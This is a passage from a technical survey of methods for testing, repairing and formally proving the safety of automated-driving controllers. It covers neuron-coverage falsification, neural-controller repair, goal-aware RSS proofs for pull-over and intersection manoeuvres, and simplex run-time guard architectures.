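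Existing search tools had mixed success with systems that use neural-network controllers. Lyu's *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes a benchmark of nine systems from seven industrial fields, with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In the benchmark study, *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), four falsification methods failed on several systems. Some of those controllers may have been correct, but the study cites the result as a reason to develop methods specifically for AI controllers.

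### Coverage over time

A search guided only by robustness may spend all its time on variations of one manoeuvre, because robustness does not measure how varied the tested behaviours are. *FalsifAI* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds information from inside the network. It starts from neuron coverage, an existing measure that counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold during a test. Higher coverage is supposed to mean that the network has behaved in more varied ways.

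A controller acts over time, so they defined eight criteria that take time into account. Here h is a threshold, k a small whole number and Δ a length of time:

| Criterion | A test covers a neuron if the neuron's output |
|---|---|
| Instant | exceeds h at some moment |
| Instant top-k | is among the k highest in its layer at some moment |
| Timed | stays above h for a period Δ |
| Timed top-k | stays among the k highest in its layer for a period Δ |
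| Positive differential | rises by more than h within a period Δ |
| Negative differential | falls by more than h within a period Δ |
| Monotonic increase | keeps rising throughout a period Δ |
| Monotonic decrease | keeps falling throughout a period Δ |

Suppose a neuron's output at half-second intervals is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, with h at 0.5 and Δ at one second. The test covers the neuron under the timed criterion, because the output stays at 0.7 or more for a second. The output also rises by 0.7 in the first second, which meets the positive differential criterion. Its largest fall within a second is 0.4, too small for the negative differential criterion. But that fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is steady, so it meets the monotonic decrease criterion.

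A neuron that stays active may correspond to a constant command, such as steady braking, while a quick change in activation may correspond to a brief command. These links are plausible guesses, since nobody knows what an individual neuron contributes.

### The FalsifAI search

FalsifAI combines coverage with the usual search for low robustness:

1. An outer loop keeps a queue of input signals, such as different ways for the front car to drive, and takes the first one.
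2. An inner loop makes small changes to this signal and simulates the results, looking for lower robustness.
3. If the robustness becomes negative, FalsifAI reports a violation.
4. Otherwise, it adds the signals that increased coverage to the queue and returns to step 1.

The researchers tested 18 networks that controlled three systems: the cruise control, a fuel controller and an electrical power converter. The tests covered six requirements and more than 12,000 runs. They compared FalsifAI with Breach, S-TaLiRo, which is another standard tool, and a search guided by how much of the input space it had covered.

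On six cruise-control networks, with 30 attempts each, FalsifAI succeeded significantly more often than Breach and S-TaLiRo. It did not always beat the search guided by input coverage, but Zhang and colleagues found neuron coverage the better guide overall. In their tally of benchmarks, the eight neuron-coverage criteria scored between two and five, with timed top-k highest, and input coverage scored one.

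The comparison with input coverage is more informative because that search needs no access to the neurons. A method might beat Breach simply by exploring more widely, so broader exploration may account for most of FalsifAI's advantage on some networks.

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) points out that some earlier methods need signals from inside the controller or the machine it controls. It proposes searching for violations with a simpler program that stands in for the network.

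Researchers at Kyushu University, NII and the University of Alberta wrote FalsifAI. The paper is linked to ERATO MMSD through Hasuo, who co-wrote it while leading the project.

### Locating the faulty neurons

Once a search has found violations, engineers need to know which part of the network to change. Lyu and colleagues' 2025 method, Tactical, uses the eight criteria to identify that part. It runs a set of tests and, using a chosen criterion for activity, counts how often each neuron is active in passing and in failing tests. In failing tests, it counts only activity before the violation, since later activity cannot have caused it.

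Tactical then gives each neuron a suspicion score. The best of the seven formulas tested was Tarantula, which comes from the debugging of ordinary programs:

score = F / (F + P)

F is the share of failing tests in which the neuron is active, and P is the same share for passing tests. A neuron that is active in 90% of failing tests and 30% of passing ones scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, while one that is active in every test scores 0.5.

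To check whether the scores point to real faults, Lyu and colleagues created 3,504 controllers with one to three faults each by changing weights in networks that had passed all their tests. The researchers used 716 of the controllers to choose settings and the rest for the evaluation.

The score was roughly the share of altered neurons that appeared on the list of suspects, averaged over lists of up to 20% of the network. Random choice scored 10%. The best criterion, positive differential, averaged 21% across 12 combinations of network and requirement, ranging from 10% to 30%. This is about twice as good as chance, but a typical list still missed most of the altered neurons.

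### Changing the weights

*Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced ContrRep, a method for repairing suspicious weights. Retraining changes all the weights and may introduce new faults, so ContrRep changes only a few. It uses differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithms used on Mazda's planner. Each candidate repair sets every suspicious weight to between half and twice its current value, and is scored by the share of tests the repaired controller passes.

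The researchers altered ten weights in each of four working controllers. They then gave ContrRep either only those ten weights or those ten plus two or four unaltered ones, to imitate imperfect fault location. The table shows the percentage of 100 tests that passed, averaged over ten repairs. The last column gives the largest average share of previously passing tests that failed after a repair.

| Controller | Weights in network | Before repair | Faulty weights only | Two extra weights | Four extra weights | Passing tests broken |
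|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 450 | 20 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 0.7% |
| Cruise control 2 | 1,800 | 24 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 0% |
| Fuel control 1 | 450 | 52 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 82.6 | 7.7% |
| Fuel control 2 | 675 | 35 | 72.9 | 43.8 | 59.6 | 36.0% |

Every average improved, but no controller returned to 100%, even when ContrRep was given the exact set of faulty weights. One likely reason is that ContrRep cannot change a weight's sign, so it cannot undo an alteration that turned a positive weight negative. The extra weights sometimes helped, probably because the search used more candidates when it had more weights to adjust.

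For the second fuel controller, the average repair with two extra weights fixed about 21 of the 65 failing tests but broke about 12 of the 35 passing ones. ContrRep's score counts this as progress because it considers only the total number of passes, although an engineer might well refuse such a repair. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) criticised existing repair techniques for the same weakness. Their later paper, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (2025), makes preserving safety an explicit aim.

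Repair also takes many simulations. With ten weights, ContrRep needs 250,000. A faster version first runs the failing tests that are closest to passing, and if one still fails, it counts the harder ones as failures without running them. It treats the passing tests similarly, starting with those closest to failing. This version needed only 16% to 57% as many simulations, but its repairs were usually somewhat worse.

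In 2025, the team combined the two methods, using ContrRep to adjust all the weights of the neurons that Tactical flagged as suspicious. They repaired 12 controllers with artificial faults and six with faults that arose in training. The 18 controllers passed between 12% and 89% of their tests before repair and all of them afterwards.

This is a much better result, but the researchers judged the repair on the same tests that guided it, and neither paper reports results on new tests. A repair could therefore fit these 100 situations and fail in others. The researchers also did not try repairing randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much Tactical contributed, and the freedom to adjust many weights may have been enough to produce the improvement.

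Both repair studies came from Kyushu University, NII and other partners. JST's Mirai programme funded the eAI project, which supported Arcaini and Ishikawa. Zhenya Zhang and Jianjun Zhao had grants from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Neither paper lists ERATO MMSD as a funder. The cruise-control repairs are thus part of eAI's contribution to driving. Ishikawa and his colleagues also developed repair methods for image classifiers. These methods can compare each output with a correct label.

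### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

FalsifAI and Tactical provide some evidence that neuron activity is related to faults. FalsifAI's searches, which were guided by neuron activity, found more violations than standard tools did, and Tactical's suspicion scores, which were based on neuron activity, identified altered neurons more often than chance.

However, the relation is unreliable. On one steam-condenser network, positive differential did no better than random choice, and for one cruise-control requirement, the instant criterion did worse than random choice. Different criteria also did best in the two studies. Timed top-k had the highest tally as a guide for FalsifAI, but its counterpart was among the worst in Tactical. For the criteria with a threshold, Tactical worked best with the lowest of the three values tried, which was at the bottom of the observed range of outputs. At that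 setting, the instant criterion is nearly a test of whether the neuron was active at all.

Neither study tests whether a controller that passes tests with high coverage has few remaining faults, which is the claim that would matter most for approving a car. To test it, researchers would need to compare test sets of equal size but different coverage on controllers with known faults. Until then, coverage is better used for choosing the next tests than for deciding when to stop testing.

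### How far this reaches towards end-to-end driving

The networks in the two repair studies had between 50 and 1,800 weights and took a few numbers as input. An end-to-end driving model may have millions or billions of weights, and it turns camera images and other sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. Elimelech and colleagues note that falsification research on autonomous systems typically uses simple cases such as cruise control, where the tool can freely vary the position of the car in front.

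Simulation time is another obstacle. If each of ContrRep's 250,000 simulations covered 50 seconds of driving and ran in real time, a single repair would take 145 days on one machine. A large model would probably also have far more than ten suspicious weights.

Tests from outside already work on larger models. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, tested Transfuser, InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive in the CARLA simulator. They chose difficult situations in which a safe course of action still exists, so that any failure is the autopilot's fault. In a merge, for instance, the car must be able either to stop before the junction or to go first. Going first is safe if the approaching car is at least

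B + V × T

metres away, where V is the speed limit, B the braking distance from that speed and T the time the merging car needs to get through. If V is 20 metres per second, B is 40 metres and T is 4 seconds, the distance is 120 metres. The hardest fair test places the approaching car at exactly this distance.

Li and colleagues found similarities and differences between the failures of these models and those of four conventional autopilots with separate modules. Their assessments also differed significantly from those of the CARLA Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. Such tests, like those of Tran and colleagues, show the situations in which a model fails, but not which weights to change. End-to-end models are also less deterministic, which would make repair harder still because a candidate repair's score would be unreliable.

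### Compared with a proof around a black box

A successful search finds a specific situation in which the controller fails, and a good repair makes the controller itself drive better. A proof that treats the controller as a black box does neither, although it can guarantee that a guard prevents collisions under stated assumptions. That guarantee can hold even if the controller is so poor that the guard constantly intervenes and the car hardly makes progress.

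In return, the proof also covers untested situations that meet its assumptions, and it remains valid after a repair or a complete retraining.

A third option is to prove the network itself safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer do this over unlimited time in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) by linking the network to an envelope of control actions. Such a proof gives more information about the controller than a proof about the safeguards around it, but it applies only to the network that was checked, so engineers who change the weights have to check the new network.

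## Proving rules for whole manoeuvres

A car that keeps every RSS distance avoids collisions, but it may never get where it needs to go. Suppose an automated car in the passing lane of a motorway has to make an emergency stop on the shoulder, and there is a row of cars in the slow lane. While a car in the slow lane is too close, the automated car brakes or stays where it is. By the time a gap opens, it may have passed the stopping place. NII's *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) describes this failure, in which short-sighted collision avoidance under the ordinary rules kept a car from changing lanes.

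Automated cars need this manoeuvre when something goes wrong, such as when the driver does not take over in time. If the driving system fails on an expressway, stopping suddenly in the lane could cause a rear-end collision. Takada told NII Today that the law does not define safe deceleration for such a stop, and that a proved rule would make things much clearer for designers.

*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS so that a rule also guarantees reaching a goal. Goal-aware RSS (GA-RSS) requires planning over several steps. For example, a car may have to accelerate past a neighbouring car, or slow down to let it pass, before it can reach the shoulder. A rule based only on the current gap does not include such a plan.

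### Statements about programs

The logic behind GA-RSS builds on Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for proving facts about software. Its basic statement is the Hoare triple

{C} P {Q}.

The Hoare triple {C} P {Q} means that if the precondition C is true before the program P runs, the postcondition Q is true afterwards. For example, {x ≥ 3} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 4} is true, because adding 1 to a number that is at least 3 gives at least 4.

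A triple covers only the start and the end of a run. If P is a driving program and Q means "the car is standing on the shoulder", a program that hits another car on the way could still satisfy the triple. Differential Floyd-Hoare logic (dFHL), the project's own system, therefore adds a safety condition S:

{C} P {Q} : S.

This statement is true if, whenever P starts in a state where C holds, P finishes with Q true and S holds throughout. C is the condition of an RSS rule, and P is its proper response. An ordinary RSS rule needs only S, which excludes collisions, while a goal-aware rule also uses Q.

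### How the logic treats motion

Ordinary programs change their variables in steps, but a car's position and speed change continuously. dFHL has a command for this, written "dwhile", which follows a set of differential equations as long as a condition is true. With x for position, v for speed and a dash for the rate of change, braking at a rate b until the car stands still is

dwhile (v > 0) { x′ = v, v′ = −b }.

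One way to prove something about this command is to solve the equations and check the solution. Another, useful when no convenient solution exists, is to reason without solving them. *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) explains this second method with three quantities: an invariant, a variant and a terminator.

Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 14²/(2 × 4) = 24.5 metres to stop. Let D be the distance left to the stopping point. The three quantities are then as follows:

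- The invariant is D − v²/(2b). While the car brakes, D and v²/(2b) both shrink at v metres per second, so their difference stays the same. If the car starts braking exactly 24.5 metres before the stopping point, the difference is always zero. After 1.75 seconds, for instance, its speed is 7 metres per second and it has 6.125 metres left, which is 7²/8.
- The variant is the speed v, which falls until it reaches zero and the command ends. At that moment D must also be zero, so the car stands exactly at the stopping point.
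- The terminator is −b, a bound on how quickly the variant changes. It is needed because a falling quantity may never reach zero. If the car's speed halved every second, the car would slow down forever without stopping. Here the speed falls by 4 metres per second every second, so the car stops after 3.5 seconds.

Eberhart and colleagues use the same method to prove the following-distance rule. Their printed invariant swaps the positions of the two cars, so it is false from the start. Readers will easily see what they meant, but a program that checks every step would reject it.

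Proofs of consecutive steps combine by a simple rule. If {C} P₁ {M} : S and {M} P₂ {Q} : S are both true, then so is

{C} P₁; P₂ {Q} : S,

where the semicolon means "and then". The intermediate condition M is what P₁ must achieve and what P₂ needs in order to begin. Proof engineers can therefore handle a long manoeuvre one step at a time, provided each step ends in a state from which the next one works.

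### The pull-over, worked backwards

In the pull-over scenario, the subject vehicle starts in the passing lane and must stop at a given point on the shoulder. Car 3 is ahead of it in the same lane. Cars 1 and 2 are in the slow lane, with car 2 in front. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, set out the steps for the case in which the subject vehicle merges between cars 1 and 2:

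| Step | Goal | Safety condition | Proper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get ready to merge | Match car 2's speed, with a safe gap to cars 1 and 2 | Keep the RSS distance from car 3 | Accelerate, cruise and brake in one of four ways |
| 2. Change to the slow lane | Be entirely in the slow lane | Keep the RSS distance from cars 2 and 3, and go no faster than car 2 | Cruise, then brake |
| 3. Change to the shoulder | Be entirely on the shoulder | Keep the RSS distance from car 2, and go no faster than car 2 | Cruise, then brake |
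| 4. Stop | Stand still at the stopping point | Stay on the shoulder and within the speed limit | Cruise, then brake |

The safety conditions also limit acceleration, and braking must stay within the comfortable rate b. The derivation starts with step 4, because the final goal is known only there. For each earlier step, the engineer computes the condition under which the response achieves that step's goal and makes the next step's precondition true.

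**Step 4.** The car can stop in time if it is on the shoulder and D ≥ v²/(2b). If it has distance to spare, it cruises for D/v − v/(2b) seconds before braking. At 14 metres per second with 100 metres left, it cruises for 5.4 seconds and brakes for 3.5.

**Step 3.** The car must arrive on the shoulder with D still at least v²/(2b). It cruises until D equals v²/(2b), then brakes for the rest of the lane change, which keeps the two equal as the car slows. The precondition is therefore again D ≥ v²/(2b), together with the RSS distance from car 2 and a speed no higher than car 2's, so the gap to car 2 cannot shrink if car 2 keeps its speed.

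The car must also still be moving when it crosses the line. At 14 metres per second with 24.5 metres left, it stops after 3.5 seconds, so a lane change that takes four seconds would leave it standing across two lanes. Kobayashi and colleagues' precondition does not exclude this. Their model represents the lane change by a timer, with no sideways position, so even a stationary car can finish changing lanes.

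The argument for step 2 is the same, except that the subject vehicle is in both lanes for a while and needs a safe gap to car 3 as well as car 2.

**Step 1** involves the real decision. In an invented example, the subject vehicle is level with car 1, car 2 is 30 metres ahead, and all the cars travel at 14 metres per second. Kobayashi and colleagues use the RSS distance without a response time, which comes to 24.5 − 12.25 = 12.25 metres with the braking rates of 4 and 8 metres per second squared from the earlier car-following example. The subject vehicle must therefore get between 12.25 and 17.75 metres ahead of car 1 and return to 14 metres per second.

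It can do this by accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds, to 20 metres per second, and then braking for one and a half seconds. This puts it 13.5 metres ahead of car 1 and 16.5 metres behind car 2. If each lane change takes three seconds at constant speed, the distances add up as follows:

| Part of the manoeuvre | Distance |
|---|---|
| Accelerating and braking to get ready | 76.5 m |
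| Two lane changes | 84.0 m |
| Braking on the shoulder | 24.5 m |
| Total | 185.0 m |

When the subject vehicle reaches 20 metres per second, it must also be at least 37.75 metres behind car 3. By then it has gained 9 metres on car 3, so car 3 must be at least 46.75 metres ahead at the start. If car 3 is only 40 metres ahead, the precondition for this response is false and the subject vehicle has to try another response.

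The complete derivation also has a branch in which the subject vehicle brakes and merges behind car 1. Each possible response in step 1 leads to its own precondition. The GA-RSS rule's condition is that at least one of these preconditions is true, and its proper response is to carry out the matching plan to the end. While the condition holds, the subject vehicle can still reach the shoulder safely, even if it has not yet selected a plan.

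### The constant-speed assumption

The guarantee depends on the other cars keeping a constant speed. This is a much stronger assumption than the car-following rule makes, since that rule allows the front car to brake at any moment. Drivers do speed up and close gaps, sometimes on purpose. In the example, if the driver of car 1 accelerates at just 1 metre per second squared while the subject vehicle gets ready, the gap behind the subject vehicle shrinks from 13.5 metres to 3.4.

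Taken literally, the assumption also causes a problem behind the subject vehicle. The safety conditions of steps 2 and 3 do not mention car 1, although the proper response may include braking in front of it. If car 1 never changed its speed, it could then run into the subject vehicle. In their informal introduction, Eberhart and colleagues state more carefully that other cars keep their speed unless they are closer than the RSS distance to the vehicle in front, in which case they brake until the distance is safe again. This makes the rear driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, as RSS normally does.

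The constant-speed assumption makes the calculation manageable because the engineer knows where each gap will be several seconds later. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) adds a fallback for cars that change speed. The fallback avoids collisions but does not guarantee reaching the shoulder.

### Comparing the rules in use

Hasuo and colleagues tested the rules by letting them take over from an existing controller when an RSS condition was about to fail. Hasuo, in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, shows two situations with three versions of the car:

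| Version | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | Cuts in dangerously | Reaches the shoulder safely but slowly |
| With original RSS | Does not reach the shoulder | Reaches the shoulder safely but slowly |
| With GA-RSS | Brakes, merges behind the other car and reaches the shoulder | Accelerates, merges in front and reaches the shoulder |

In the first situation, the original rule stops the car from cutting in, but the car then misses its goal. The second situation is more surprising because the stronger guarantee leads to bolder driving. Accelerating past a car to stop looks risky, and without a proof there is reason to avoid it. GA-RSS guarantees in advance that the whole plan works, provided the other cars keep their speed.

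The 2022 paper concludes that the rules are effective both for avoiding collisions and for reaching the goal. The two situations show why, but not how often GA-RSS would help in ordinary traffic, or how often its condition would be false from the start because there is no suitable gap.

### What the software checks

Hasuo divides the derivation of a rule into four stages:

1. Split the scenario into smaller ones with clear goals.
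2. Choose a proper response for each.
3. Compute the preconditions backwards from the final goal.
4. Combine the results into one rule.

The software mainly supports the logical work of the last two stages. It checks whether each step of the reasoning is valid, and the computer algebra program Mathematica does part of the calculation. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a regulator or a competitor could in principle check a finished proof without repeating the work.

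People still have to split the scenario and think of the responses. If nobody thinks of merging behind car 1, the rule is still correct, but its condition is false in some situations the car could have handled. People must also decide what to assume about other drivers and check whether the formulas describe the intended manoeuvre. A model can permit something that no car can do, as with the stationary car that completes a lane change.

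Kobayashi and colleagues later modelled the stop and the change to the shoulder in Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a rough model and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new model conforms to the previous one. The tool generated the statements to prove, but the researchers had to prove them all by hand because its automatic provers handled poorly the real numbers needed for positions and speeds.

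### Turning across oncoming traffic

Intersections are harder than motorways because the cars' paths cross. Karimi and Duggirala found in 2022 that an autopilot in the CARLA simulator drove dangerously at an intersection even with a library of RSS rules as a safeguard. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the library's rule, which was essentially the rule for following a car in a single lane.

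The researchers studied a right turn in a country that drives on the left, so the subject vehicle crosses the path of an oncoming car. Both have a green light. The collision zone is the area where their paths overlap, and the researchers count it as a collision if both cars are in the zone at once. The proper response is to brake to a stop as quickly as possible. The task was to find the positions and speeds from which this response is safe.

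The answer depends on who enters the zone first and on how each driver reacts. A subject vehicle travelling at 12 metres per second needs 18 metres to stop, given the study's response time of 0.3 seconds and braking rate of 5 metres per second squared. If the zone is 20 metres away, the vehicle stops in time whatever the oncoming car does, but if the zone is 15 metres away, it enters after 1.6 seconds and stops inside. That stop is safe only if the oncoming car has already left the zone or can still stop before it. An oncoming car that starts at 15 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until it reacts would need about 68 metres to stop.

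Each car can be before, inside or beyond the zone, and can be reacting, braking or standing still. These combine into many cases, and a person listing them by hand can easily miss one.

### Hybrid control flow graphs

Haydon and colleagues therefore described each part of the situation separately, using hybrid control flow graphs. Such a graph consists of locations joined by arrows. Each location has differential equations for the motion there, and each arrow has a condition. The system stays in a location until the condition on an outgoing arrow becomes true, then follows that arrow.

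The model contains six small graphs, three for each car:

- The position graph records whether the car is before, inside or beyond the zone.
- The speed graph records how the car is accelerating or braking, or that it has stopped.
- The timer graph measures the response time. The oncoming car's timer starts when the subject vehicle enters the zone.

A program combines the six graphs into one large graph that contains every possible order of events. Since nobody knows how the oncoming car will behave, the model includes the fastest and slowest possible versions of it. It treats the zone as occupied from when the fastest version could arrive until the slowest would have left.

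The algorithm then looks for a condition at each location under which everything that follows is safe:

1. It assigns "false" to every location where both cars are in the zone, because no condition can make such a state safe.
2. It assigns "true" to the final locations, where one car has passed the zone or both have stopped.
3. It works backwards through the graph. For each arrow out of a location, it computes when the system will take that arrow and arrive with the next location's condition true. It joins these results with "or" to get the condition for the location itself.
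4. The condition it computes for the starting location is the RSS condition.

This is the same backward reasoning as in the pull-over, but a computer goes through the cases. The graph must not contain loops, and the equations in this case have simple solutions. The program ran for a couple of minutes and spent most of that time checking formulas with Z3, an automatic theorem prover. It also needed some hints from people, such as the fact that a car inside the zone has passed the zone's near edge. Haydon and colleagues considered these hints straightforward and expected that later versions would not need them.

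### How cautious the intersection rule is

A condition that was never true would be safe but useless, so the researchers checked how often theirs gave a false alarm. They chose nine starting positions and six starting speeds for each car, which gives 9 × 9 × 6 × 6 = 2,916 situations. They simulated each situation eight times, with the oncoming car's acceleration ranging from −5 to 2 metres per second squared, or 23,328 runs in total.

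| | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in at least one of eight runs | 0 | 558 |
| No collision in any run | 2,296 | 62 |

No collision occurred when the condition was true, as the proof requires. When it was false, a collision was possible in 558 of 620 situations, or 90%. The other 62 were apparent false alarms. They make up less than 3% of all situations without a collision, so the rule is not very cautious by this measure.

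Some of the 62 may be real dangers, because the simulated oncoming car kept the same acceleration until it had to brake, while the proof also covers drivers who speed up or slow down before then. But the simulation shares the model's assumptions, including that the oncoming driver brakes 0.3 seconds after the turning car enters the zone. The absence of collisions therefore confirms that the program computed the condition correctly, but isn't evidence about real drivers, who often take longer to react.

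In some of the dangerous situations, only a few of the eight runs ended in a collision. A search could miss these collisions, but the proof covers every behaviour between the two extremes.

The condition applies to a single response. A car that cannot stop safely might still get through by accelerating, but that response needs its own analysis. A complete rule for the turn would combine several responses, as the pull-over rule does. It would also have to cover pedestrians, cyclists and more cars, since this study assumes that only one other vehicle matters.

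### The labour of deriving rules

NII estimated in 2022 that its workflow and software cut the time to derive rules for a complex scenario to a few weeks. Hasuo gives a similar figure of about one person-month per scenario. At that rate, 300 scenarios (a cautious reading of his "hundreds") would take 25 person-years. A large carmaker could afford this, and it would cost far less than driving billions of test miles. Hasuo aims to complete the collection by 2035, according to NII Today.

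It is harder to judge whether the number of scenarios will stay in the hundreds. Hasuo notes that different traffic laws and customs require different rules. Small changes to a scenario, such as a fourth car in the pull-over or a slow lane that ends, also change the preconditions and possibly the available responses. NII Today reports that engineers can reuse a proof in similar scenarios. But Kobayashi and colleagues chose to reuse only their general strategy, not their models, even between two steps of the same pull-over, because each step involves different variables and safety conditions. The estimates also assume that human engineers write the proofs, so they may fall if AI systems do this work.

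Hasuo points out that the collection of rules can only grow, because a proved rule stays proved. NII adds that the rules do not depend on the manufacturer or the type of vehicle. However, a rule can remain true but stop being useful. For instance, if cars with better brakes exceed the assumed braking rate, engineers have to insert a new value, and the longer gaps this requires may make the manoeuvre impossible in traffic where it used to work.

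### More detailed proofs

Other researchers have proved facts about vehicles in more detail. The proof tool KeYmaera X uses André Platzer's differential dynamic logic, which *Slow Down, Move Over* used to express RSS. Hasuo says dFHL is not very different from this logic in theory, but is simpler for the engineers who write the proofs. The project therefore mainly contributes the method of splitting manoeuvres and computing conditions backwards.

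Rizaldi and colleagues (2018) used Isabelle, a general proof assistant, to verify a motion planner down to the rounding errors in its arithmetic. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the driving task was rather simple, since the car had to avoid one stationary object and the controller was fully known. Haydon and colleagues suggest that verifying in such detail reduces scalability and flexibility, although they do not measure this.

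A GA-RSS proof leaves out this kind of detail and assumes that the car carries out the proper response perfectly. A car travelling at 14 metres per second that brakes at 3.9 metres per second squared instead of 4 needs 25.1 metres to stop instead of 24.5, so it overshoots its stopping point by about 60 centimetres. Engineers can allow for this by using a lower braking rate in the rule, but they need separate evidence of how accurately the real car follows its commands.

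## Guarding an unverified controller at run time

A proved rule only helps if the car obeys it, and it is very hard to prove that a complex planner does. Engineers can instead leave the planner unverified and add a simple program that takes over before the planner breaks the rule.

### The simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described such a design in 1998, as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system keeps running. Their simplex architecture has three parts:

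- The advanced controller drives most of the time. It aims for comfort, progress and fuel economy as well as safety, and it may be a black box.
- The baseline controller puts safety first and is simple enough to verify.
- The decision module monitors the situation and chooses which controller drives.

Hasuo points out that an RSS rule fits this design directly. The decision module checks the RSS condition, and the baseline controller carries out the proper response. If the response makes the condition true again, the decision module can return control to the advanced controller.

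In the earlier car-following example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the required gap is 34.1 metres. While the gap is larger than required, the planner can take any action, including accelerating. When the gap is about to fall below the required distance, the baseline controller takes over and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

### Why the advanced controller can be a black box

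The switch ensures that the advanced controller drives only while the RSS condition is true and that the baseline controller always starts with the condition true, as Hasuo's theorem about compliant cars requires. Neither fact depends on how the advanced controller chooses its commands. In the formal version by Eberhart and colleagues, the only safety statement about the advanced controller is trivially true of every program. The advanced controller can therefore be a neural network.

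The proof does depend on several other things:

- The measurements must be correct. If the car measures a gap of 40 metres when the real gap is 30, the decision module does not switch.
- The switch must happen in time. The 34.1 metres allow for a response time of 0.3 seconds. If the response takes 0.4 seconds, the car needs 37.2 metres. In the worst case, it then hits the stopped car ahead at about 5 metres per second, unless it brakes harder than planned.
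- The brakes must deliver the assumed deceleration, and the baseline controller must still work if the advanced controller crashes.
- There must be a rule for the scenario, and the car must recognise which scenario it is in.

Hasuo accepts that the list of rules will be incomplete for a long time. Where no rule applies, the advanced controller drives without a guarantee. He sees being able to use an incomplete list as an advantage over verifying the whole car, because even a short list protects the car in the scenarios it covers. But the guarantee then covers only part of each journey, and someone has to find out how large that part is.

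### Switching early enough

Real controllers work in short cycles, which makes the timing of the switch harder to get right. Kobayashi and colleagues dealt with this in their Event-B model of the pull-over, which adds detail at three levels:

1. The first level treats the controller as a single unit. For the final stop on the shoulder, it requires that after every cycle the remaining distance D is at least v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate.
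2. The second level adds the two controllers and the decision module.
3. The third level adds the proper response, with timers for how long the car still has to cruise and brake.

The researchers found the correct switching condition while trying to prove that the second level conforms to the first.

In each cycle of the model, the decision module chooses which controller will drive in the next cycle. If it leaves the advanced controller in charge, that controller drives for the rest of the current cycle and all of the next, and it might accelerate as hard as possible throughout. The decision module must therefore check that D will still be large enough after two cycles of full acceleration.

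Suppose the car travels at 14 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4. With cycles of 0.1 seconds, the distances are as follows:

| The car starts its proper response | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Now | 24.5 m |
| After one cycle of full acceleration | 26.6 m |
| After two cycles of full acceleration | 28.8 m |

With 27 metres left, the decision module orders a switch to the baseline controller. The advanced controller drives for one more cycle, but even if it accelerates fully, the baseline controller can still stop in time. With half-second cycles, the decision module would have to switch whenever less than 47 metres remained.

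Kobayashi and colleagues let the advanced controller behave arbitrarily within certain limits, including the car's maximum acceleration and the speed limit. The car physically cannot exceed its maximum acceleration, but nothing in the model prevents a planner from breaking the speed limit. A real car would need another component to cap its speed, or a switching condition that also covers speeding.

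Preparing to merge is more complicated because the baseline controller can choose among four responses. The researchers represented all four as one sequence of accelerating, cruising and braking, with a variable duration for each part. The model also records which response the controller chose, because each has its own precondition. The model leaves out measurement errors, which Kobayashi and colleagues suggest handling with safety margins.

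### A second layer for when other cars change speed

The goal-aware rule for the pull-over assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes, a simplex architecture built on this rule alone loses its guarantee. Eberhart and colleagues therefore put one simplex architecture inside another:

| Controller | Assumption about other cars | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | None | None |
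| First baseline controller, with the goal-aware rule | They keep a constant speed | No collision, and the car stops at the chosen point on the shoulder |
| Second baseline controller, with the ordinary distance rule | They may change speed, but keep a safe distance behind the subject vehicle | No collision |

One decision module switches between the advanced controller and the two baseline controllers, and another switches between the baseline controllers. Engineers call this graceful degradation, because the car loses only part of its guarantee. Oboril and Scholl had already added a layer to RSS for cases where its assumptions fail, but they did not formally verify it.

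### Separating assumptions from guarantees

The project's logic dFHL uses statements of the form {C} P {Q} : S, where the condition S holds throughout the program P. In the pull-over proof, S combined the constant speed of the other cars with the subject vehicle's own safe distances. The subject vehicle controls only the distances. Eberhart and colleagues therefore split S into an assumption A and a guarantee G, which gives statements with five parts:

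A : {C} P {Q} : G.

Suppose P starts with C true. If A stays true, then G also stays true, P finishes, and Q is true at the end. If A fails at some moment, G is guaranteed to hold only until then.

The logic also has a new construct, P ↓ C, or "P as long as C". It runs P and interrupts it as soon as C becomes false. An ordinary loop checks its condition only between complete runs of the program inside it, so a loop around a four-second lane change could react to a braking car up to four seconds late. To interrupt continuous motion, the logic adds C to the condition under which the motion continues. Braking to a standstill as long as C holds becomes

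dwhile (v > 0 ∧ C) { x′ = v, v′ = −b }.

A fallback runs P₁ while C holds and switches to P₂ if C fails. In the paper's introductory example, a car follows another in a single lane and has to reach a target point before it stops. P₁ slows the car to a minimum speed, cruises to the target and then brakes. P₂ brakes to a standstill immediately. C holds while the car in front stays above the minimum speed.

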